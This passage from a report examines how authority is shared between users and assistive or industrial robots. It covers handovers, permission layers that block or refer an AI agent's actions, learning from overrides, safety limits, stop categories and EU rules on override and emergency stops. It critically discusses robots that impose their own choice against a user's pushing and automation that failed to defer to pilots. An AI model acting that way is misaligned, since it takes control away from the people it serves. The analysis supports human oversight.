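The user's authority depends on numbers the designer chooses. If the better bottle were worth 12 points more in the example above, the robot would insist on it even against someone who never gave way, because ten steps of disagreement would lose only 10 points. The method also depends on the robot being right about which bottle is better. The experiment measured performance by whether the robot's higher-ranked goal was reached, so the result doesn't show that users would be better off with a robot that had misjudged their reasons.

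The model cannot distinguish a user who stops pushing because her hand hurts from one who has changed her mind, so the robot may impose its choice most on people who tire easily and are least able to resist. When the robot selects a different bottle from the one the user was steering toward, a brief message explaining why, with a button to refuse, would get a clearer answer with less effort from the user.

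### Announced handovers and delays

A robot that can recognise its own difficulties can ask for help, so the user doesn't have to watch it constantly. Hagenow and colleagues describe two common ways to decide when the robot should hand over control. Some robots do so at fixed points in a task, which lets people plan their time but can produce needless requests. For example, a surgical robot that always hands over for suturing will do so even when it could have done the suturing itself. Other robots hand over when their confidence drops, such as when they leave the intended path or can't find a good plan.

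A robot can hand control back to the user without making the user steer. In *Design of a High-level Teleoperation Interface*, White, Bisland and colleagues (2020) had 25 people stack three cups with a humanoid robot by clicking on what to pick up and where to put it. If a cup didn't rise when the robot tried to lift it, a window let the user try again, cancel or continue. The user needed "continue" because up to 30 percent of the reported failures were false alarms, which happened when something blocked the camera's view of the marker on the cup.

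People finished faster and reported less workload with reliable autonomy than with a gamepad. The researchers then made the robot miss 15, 30 or 45 percent of its grasps. Completion times rose, but the only significant change in reported workload was more frustration at 45 percent than at 15 percent. Nineteen of the 25 participants preferred clicking to the gamepad when the error rate was below 30 percent, and only one person changed preference at 45 percent.

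An unreliable robot can therefore remain acceptable if correcting it takes one click. But the robot detected only failed lifts, so a user would have had to notice if it picked up the wrong cup. Most participants also had engineering backgrounds and only one simple task to watch.

#### Showing who is in control

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, drew 14 design rules from a review of 120 articles and revised them after feedback from practitioners. One rule is that a display should always show the current mode, the system's goal in that mode and what would trigger a mode change. The system should also give clear notice when the mode changes. The signal can also be tactile. Hagenow and colleagues cite work in which touch feedback indicated how much autonomy the robot had and improved users' experience.

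Another rule is that people must be able to take full control. Jalaeian and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of automation that did not defer to its pilots, although those pilots did have an override. A third rule is that people should be able to do the task without fully relying on the automation. Many users of assistive arms cannot do this, so for them "full control" may have to mean choosing among actions that the robot carries out. Jalaeian and colleagues call for practical tests of the rules.

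#### Delays before the robot takes control back

The building search used a delay of a couple of seconds, and a longer one might prevent some of the struggles over control seen there. In *SAPS*, when a user opens or closes the real robot's gripper, the software can't change it again for five seconds. This helps prevent the robot from dropping an object just after the user has grasped it.

Five seconds is an arbitrary limit, though. A user who needs eight seconds to bring a cup to the table could still drop it on the way. It would be safer to keep the gripper closed until she opens it or explicitly returns control of it to the robot. *SAPS* also has no delay for the arm's movements, which the robot takes over again as soon as the joystick is still. A user who stops to look at what is happening therefore sets the robot moving again.

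Sudden changes of control also have drawbacks. *Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation* (2026), on moving microscopic objects with magnets, describes an earlier system that saved time by switching outright between person and software but made abrupt transitions. It recommends shifting authority gradually. The driving study on conflict also recommends smooth, effortless interventions, but it calls for a clear allocation of authority as well, and a gradual shift makes it harder to tell who is in control. One way to reconcile these aims is to make the change immediate when the user takes over and slow, with a signal, when the robot resumes, because the user needs control at once in an emergency and the robot can usually wait.

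### Rules set in advance

Users can take their time over decisions made before a task starts. Hagenow and colleagues describe robots that ask users beforehand how to grasp an object, in what order to do things or what an ambiguous instruction means. Users can also program the robot themselves, and the household survey suggested that people feel much more agency over a robot they have taught than over one a stranger has programmed. Advance instructions fail when something changes. For example, a robot told always to use the blue cup needs a new instruction if a guest has already taken that cup.

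Another approach is to decide in advance which actions will need permission. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) designed a software layer between an AI agent and the robot it runs. When the agent proposes an action, such as grasping an object, the layer checks it against written rules and can allow it, modify it, block it or refer it to a person. The rules can differ between a simulation, a real robot and a space shared with people, without any change to the agent.

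Qin and colleagues list five modes of human authority. The table gives the difficulties a person using an assistive arm might face.

| Mode | What the person can do | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Approval required | Confirm an action before it starts | Frequent requests, which she may start to approve without looking |
| Approval on escalation | Decide only in situations that the software treats as high-risk | The software may not recognise the risk |
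| Interrupt enabled | Pause or stop the robot at any time | She has to notice the problem in time |
| Takeover enabled | Assume direct control | She has to be able to steer |
| Review only | Inspect what happened afterwards | It comes too late to prevent harm |

The choice between the two approval modes greatly affects how often the robot interrupts the user. If an arm performs 40 actions an hour and two count as high-risk, asking for approval only for high-risk actions produces two requests instead of 40. But reaching for the wrong cup is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the user would still need a way to stop the arm. For many homes, a sensible design would require approval for a short list of dangerous actions, such as handling hot liquids or medication, and provide a stop control for everything else.

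In 1,000 randomised simulated trials by Qin and colleagues, the system blocked 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during an action, unsafe actions continued in 22.2 percent of cases with the system and 100 percent without it. The system detected 61.3 percent of violations that arose during execution, but this figure mostly reflects the detection rates the researchers assumed for the simulated monitor, which were 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent depending on the environment and averaged 60 percent. The trials also can't show whether people would read the approval requests carefully.

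The same software could give a user more or less control over the robot, depending on who writes the rules. In this design, the rules combine the type of environment, the organisation's policy and the settings for human authority. A care home, for example, could require staff approval for something a resident wants to do alone.

### Learning from overrides

All these designs leave the user to correct the same mistake repeatedly. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) points out that ordinary shared control changes what the robot does for the moment but teaches it nothing. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that comply when someone pushes them, then return to their original path when the person lets go.

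Losey and colleagues instead treat a push as evidence about what the person wants. For example, if she presses the arm down while it is carrying a cup, the robot can infer that it should carry cups lower and keep doing so after she lets go. They report better task performance and higher satisfaction when robots learned this way. But one push can have several explanations. She may have wanted the cup lower, or further from a lamp, or her hand may have slipped. Their method therefore tries to limit unintended learning from imprecise corrections.

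#### Corrections to large pretrained models

*EXPO-FT* (2026) applies the same idea to vision-language-action models, which plan a short sequence of movements at a time. If a person corrects the fourth to sixth movements of a ten-step sequence, the robot carries out and records her three movements for training in place of its own, and leaves the other seven unchanged. The last four may no longer fit after her correction, because the robot planned them before she stepped in.

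Copying corrections has limits because people don't always correct a robot well. *Q-OIL* (2026) used a simulated supervisor that succeeded only about 50 to 70 percent of the time, to match how often real interventions succeed. *BEE* (2026) deals with this problem by learning where people's corrections are consistent. If their corrections all move a plug to the same sideways position but to different heights, the robot stays close to that sideways position and experiments with the height.

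*BEE* succeeded in 91.2 percent of attempts on average, compared with 57.5 and 42.1 percent for two other training methods. It also needed the fewest human interventions on every real-world task.

A recorded movement doesn't include the reason for it. *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (2025) pairs each physical correction with a written command, but a simple rule generates the command from the direction in which the person moved the arm over five steps, so the command doesn't include the reason either. *OopsieRecover* (2026) adds the person's own words and the moment they took over, which a model uses to propose explanations, such as that the robot should not tilt a mug while putting it down. Its average progress through real-world tasks was 61.0 percent, compared with 35.1 percent for the next-best method, and the corrections carried over to new objects and scenes.

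These large gains suggest that asking a user for a few words after an override is worthwhile. But in this kind of training, the person correcting the robot is usually trying to make it succeed at a fixed task. A home user may pull the arm back because the phone rang or she wants tea today instead of coffee. A robot that learned from every override could become worse at serving her, so she should be able to see what it has learned and delete it.

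There is less evidence that overrides become rarer in everyday use. The *BEE* result compares training methods, and *SAPS* leaves the robot's model unchanged, so its users would have to keep making the same corrections. *Habilis-β* (2026) recommends reporting the average operating time between interventions and notes that few standard tests measure how long a robot can run without one. This average would rise if the robot needed fewer corrections, but also if people stopped paying attention, which is a problem for any measure based on counting takeovers.

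Data from simulated people are a poor substitute for data from real people. *Q-OIL* found that how a study models when a simulated supervisor steps in can change which training method looks best. One method improved when interventions came at random but did worse when they followed the robot's poor actions. Another method did well when interventions followed poor actions.

#### When overrides make training harder

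Frequent overrides can also interfere with learning. In *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots*, Yousefi, Chen and Sharf (2023) trained software to help operate a feller-buncher, a machine that cuts and gathers trees. In simulation, the reward gave equal weight to doing the task well and staying close to the operator's commands. In a version where the operator's action replaced the software's with a probability of 80 percent, training became much harder and the software learned a worse strategy.

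Yousefi and colleagues suggest that the operator may have aims that the designed reward doesn't capture. Another likely reason is that the software's own choices took effect on only about one step in five, so it had little chance to learn their consequences. The damage would be worse if the software attributed the result of the operator's action to its own proposal. *EXPO-FT* avoids that error by recording the action the robot carried out, which may be part of why corrections can help one system and hinder another.

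This result comes from a single simulated comparison with a very high override rate, and it measures training rather than use, so it doesn't show that people should lose the option to override. Yousefi and colleagues also found that training with an erratic operator went more smoothly when they halved the reward for following the operator's commands. Software is easier to train if it can give less weight to people's commands, but that would defeat the purpose of shared autonomy. Designers could train the software without overrides and add them later, but it wouldn't have been trained to resume from wherever a user had left the machine.

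### Fixed safety limits

Some designs set limits that neither the robot nor the user can cross. Hagenow and colleagues describe virtual fixtures that keep surgical instruments out of dangerous regions, and filters that alter a user's unsafe commands to a wheelchair, drone or car. Many of these filters change the command as little as possible. The software in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* can lower the force and speed of a grasp when people share the space.

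Built-in limits, such as a cap on how hard a robot arm can press against a user's face, work even when nobody reacts in time, and they don't depend on a guess about the user's goal. They protect users from their own slips on the joystick as well as from the software's errors. Users who know this might feel freer to experiment with manual control.

The objection to a limit is that it takes effect only when the user tries to do something the designer has ruled out. It therefore removes her authority when the two disagree, and she may be right. For example, a wheelchair 65 centimetres wide has 7.5 centimetres to spare on each side in an 80-centimetre doorway, so a rule that keeps it 10 centimetres from every obstacle would shut its user out of the room. A rule against touching the user's face would prevent a robotic arm from shaving her or scratching an itch there.

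Limits also depend on sensors, which sometimes fail. If a wheelchair's sensors register a shadow as a step, the wheelchair will stop, and a user who can't override the limit will be stuck. But a limit that the operator couldn't override would have kept the rescue robot from going through the Plexiglas.

Designers can relax limits without removing them. Hagenow and colleagues cite a system that lets a user pass closer to obstacles when it measures that she is paying close attention. This is better than a fixed distance, but it makes her authority depend on the system's estimate of her attention, which could be wrong if she has unusual eye or head movements. A simpler option is to let her cross the boundary at very low speed after she confirms that she means to.

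Limits on speed and force are also easier to justify than limits on where the robot may go, because a slow, gentle arm can still shave its user and a slow wheelchair can still get through the door. But some tasks, such as opening a jar, need force, and a slow robot takes longer over everything. A user could agree on different limits for different tasks with her therapist or the manufacturer, as long as no setting disables the emergency stop.

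## What safety standards and laws require of stop and override controls

European Union law requires most machinery sold in the EU to have an emergency stop that no setting can disable. Safety rules are much stricter about stopping a robot than about other controls, such as a way to finish the task by hand. Some of these rules are laws. Others are voluntary standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), though customers and regulators often insist on them. In the EU, a manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard can presume it complies with the matching parts of the law.

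### Buttons and switches

An emergency stop is usually a large red button that a person presses when somebody is in danger. A protective stop is triggered automatically, such as when a sensor detects someone stepping into a robot arm's workspace. A hold-to-run control moves the machine only while the operator keeps pressing it. An enabling switch allows the other controls to work only while the operator holds it. On an industrial robot's handheld controller, this switch usually has three positions, and the robot can move only in the middle one. The robot stops if the operator lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either.

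The EU's consolidated Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026) requires the emergency stop to work in every operating mode. Once someone uses it, the machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately releases the device, and releasing it may permit a restart but must not cause one. The regulation treats the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards. It exempts portable machines that people hold or guide by hand, and machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

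The regulation requires hold-to-run controls for most movements of powered lifting machines and for machines that a driver controls on foot, but not for robots in general. The law therefore sets no single response to letting go of the joystick, which stops some arms and gives others full control. Hold-to-run would suit an alarmed user better, but someone with weak hands could not keep a switch pressed through a whole meal. Designers must allow for differences in operators' strength and stamina. Someone who can't lift their hands can't use a red button on the base of the arm, so they might need a switch worked by head movement or breath.

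### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

| Category | What happens to the power | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off at once | A factory arm's controller fails, so the safety circuit cuts the motors' power and the brakes clamp the joints |
| 1 | It stays on until the robot has stopped, then goes off | An arm carrying a tray slows down smoothly, sets its brakes and switches off its motors |
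| 2 | It stays on | A feeding arm holds the spoon still while the user coughs, then continues |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. The Machinery Regulation doesn't use these numbers, but it allows an "operational stop" that, like category 2, keeps the power on, if the machine monitors that it is standing still. Without that monitoring, a software fault could set the powered motors moving again.

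Motors can help to slow a heavy arm, so cutting their power at once isn't always the quickest way to stop it. Suppose an arm moves at 0.25 metres a second, its controller takes 0.1 seconds to react, and it then slows by 1 metre per second every second. It travels 2.5 centimetres before braking and 3.1 centimetres while braking, or 5.6 centimetres in total. It would usually travel much further than that in the time a person takes to react.

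### When stopping is dangerous

The Machinery Regulation requires that nothing the machine holds falls or flies out, even in a power failure. It also requires the emergency stop to act "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, to trigger protective movements. These requirements can conflict. A suction gripper may drop a cup of hot tea when it loses power, but a gripper that locks shut to prevent this may trap a hand. One solution is a gripper that stays closed without power but has a manual release that a bystander can reach.

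*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* concludes that no single response is safe for every robot, because an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or touching someone. It suggests that the robot move to the state that carries the least risk in its current task. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, advises factories to approve in advance the states a robot may enter when it loses permission to act. For a robot lifting a patient out of bed, that might mean lowering them back onto the mattress, since stopping would leave them hanging.

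#### Robots that have to balance

A two-legged robot that loses power can fall on someone. According to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), though manufacturers say they know of no serious injury or death. Neura Robotics says that its 80-kilogram robot will try to recover its balance if, for example, a knee joint stops responding, and will collapse onto itself if it can't. That should reduce the area where it could hit someone, but the forces are still large. If the robot's centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases as much energy as a 20-kilogram sack dropped from 3.2 metres.

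The stop categories suit legged robots badly. An emergency stop has to end with the power off, so the robot must first sit or kneel, which takes time and requires working legs. A category 2 stop would let the robot remain standing, but it doesn't qualify as an emergency stop, and the robot can't stay still if it has to step to keep its balance.

No published ISO standard covers this problem in factories. According to the proposal for a new one, available from the MTA, a British manufacturing trade association, the industrial robot standard doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the personal-care standard doesn't cover industrial workplaces. ISO approved the project, ISO 25785-1, in May 2025. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish in about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea (2026).

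By June 2026 the text had reached the committee draft stage, which precedes a wider vote. ISO lists it as covering industrial robots that could become unstable without power. It excludes household and medical robots, and robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls. It would therefore cover a factory humanoid that shares control with its operator but not a purely remote-controlled one, although both can fall over. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. Stop buttons on different models might then do different things, so workers would need training on each model.

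### Who may take control

ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, in 2025. According to Humanoid Liability, a website about humanoid safety, the standard now incorporates earlier guidance on working beside robots and refers to "collaborative applications" instead of collaborative robots. The new term makes sense because an arm that is safe carrying a sponge may be dangerous carrying a knife.

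The standard's main rule on authority is a single point of control. While an operator is using the handheld controller, nobody can start the robot or change its mode from somewhere else. In manual mode the operator normally has to hold the enabling switch, and the usual speed limit is 250 millimetres a second. The Machinery Regulation has a similar rule for machines with several control positions. Using one position must block the others, except for their stop controls, so people at the other positions can still stop the machine.

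These rules fit switching better than blending. They don't forbid software from adding to an operator's commands, but they don't specify how much it may add. The Machinery Regulation also requires the selected mode to override all others except the emergency stop. If modes need different safety measures, the machine must have a selector that locks in each position, or another method that restricts functions to certain operators. Software that takes control back from the operator, as in the building search by Chiou and colleagues, would be hard to reconcile with a selector locked in manual.

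ISO 13482, published in 2014, is the current standard for personal-care robots. It covers robots that fetch things, support people's movements or carry people, whether they operate in autonomous, semi-autonomous or manual mode. Designers must ensure that a robot's wrong decisions don't create an unacceptable risk, but they have considerable freedom to decide what the person controls and what the robot controls. The standard excludes medical devices, including many wheelchair-mounted arms. In June 2026, a replacement that extends the standard to commercial service robots was in ISO's final approval phase.

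Under the Machinery Regulation, someone supervising an autonomous mobile machine from a distance may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while they can see its surroundings, directly or through cameras. An employee who remotely operated a robot to do a household chore, as 1X planned for NEO, would presumably come under the separate rules for remote control. Those rules require the machine to respond only to the intended controller and to stop if the driver loses control or the signal fails.

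### The Machinery Regulation and learning robots

The regulation adds requirements for machines that learn and work with some autonomy. These machines must stay within their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at all times to keep them safe. Where relevant, they must also communicate what they are going to do and why, which is close to what the blind museum visitors wanted from their suitcase robot. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A user could therefore teach a robot to carry cups lower by pushing it, but could not teach it to exceed a safe speed.

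These rules apply from 20 January 2027, when the regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive, as a 2026 Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms. Manufacturers had asked for more time. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) requested a delay to December 2027 for the cybersecurity rules, and IBF Solutions reports a request for at least 24 more months for the AI rules. EU legislators amended the regulation in July 2026 but granted neither request.

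### Article 14 of the AI Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system be able to decide not to use it, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The law requires these abilities only as far as they are "appropriate and proportionate". In a care home, the person assigned could be a nurse, so Article 14 doesn't necessarily give a resident any control over the robot that feeds her.

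Article 14 does not yet apply to any robot. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it and removed machinery from its direct scope.

| Rule | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 for listed uses, such as hiring or emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 for AI in certain products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
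| Equivalent rules for AI in machinery | Covered by Article 14 | The Commission must add them to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 |

AI in a product is high-risk only if the product, or the AI as its safety component, needs an independent assessment before sale. Surgical robots generally do. Powered wheelchairs usually belong to the lowest class of medical device, which manufacturers assess themselves, so Article 14 may never reach many of the robots that people with disabilities depend on. (EU medical device law applies the machinery requirements where they are more specific than its own, so such a robot may still need an emergency stop.)

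A robot can also come under Article 14 because of what its software does. Liang and colleagues tested a system that judged from people's faces and heart signals whether they were struggling. That could count as emotion recognition, in which case Article 14 would apply from December 2027. Models on sale before the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

The amended law adds that AI used only for non-safety aspects of assistance or convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger somebody. This would probably exempt software that highlights a cup on a screen. It is less clear whether software that moves the arm towards the cup would be exempt, because a wrong movement could hit the user's face. If a separate limit on speed and force made such a collision harmless, the manufacturer could argue that the AI was not a safety component.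 That argument would be reasonable as far as injury is concerned, but if it succeeded, the user would lose a legal claim to override software that kept choosing the wrong cup.

### What the rules leave out

The next table compares what a user might want with what the two EU laws require.

| What the user wants | Machinery Regulation | Article 14, where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| To stop the robot | An emergency stop on most machines | A stop button or similar procedure |
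| To pause and resume | Permitted, if the machine monitors the stop | An ability to intervene, in no specified form |
| To know what it will do | Required for learning machines, where relevant | Enough information to monitor it |
| To finish the task by hand | No general requirement | No requirement for manual controls that can complete the task |
| To refuse the automation and still get the service | No requirement | A right not to use the system, but no duty to provide an alternative |

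The rules therefore protect people from injury much better than they protect people's ability to get things done. Someone who stops a feeding robot halfway through lunch has used all the protection the law gives her, but she still needs a way to eat.

Requiring every robot to have a manual mode would not help users who can't do the task by joystick. It would be more useful to make manufacturers state which tasks a user can still do with the automation off, and how long those tasks take. The care provider should be responsible for providing a meal some other way, because a manufacturer can't send someone to feed the user.

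Few legal models let people refuse one robot function and keep the rest. One is a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots that China's industry ministry proposed on 2 December 2026. According to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), the standard would let users switch off a robot's emotional mode with one touch and would require their explicit confirmation before any intimate contact. A similar rule for assistive arms could let users switch off goal prediction while keeping the joystick, speed limits and emergency stop.
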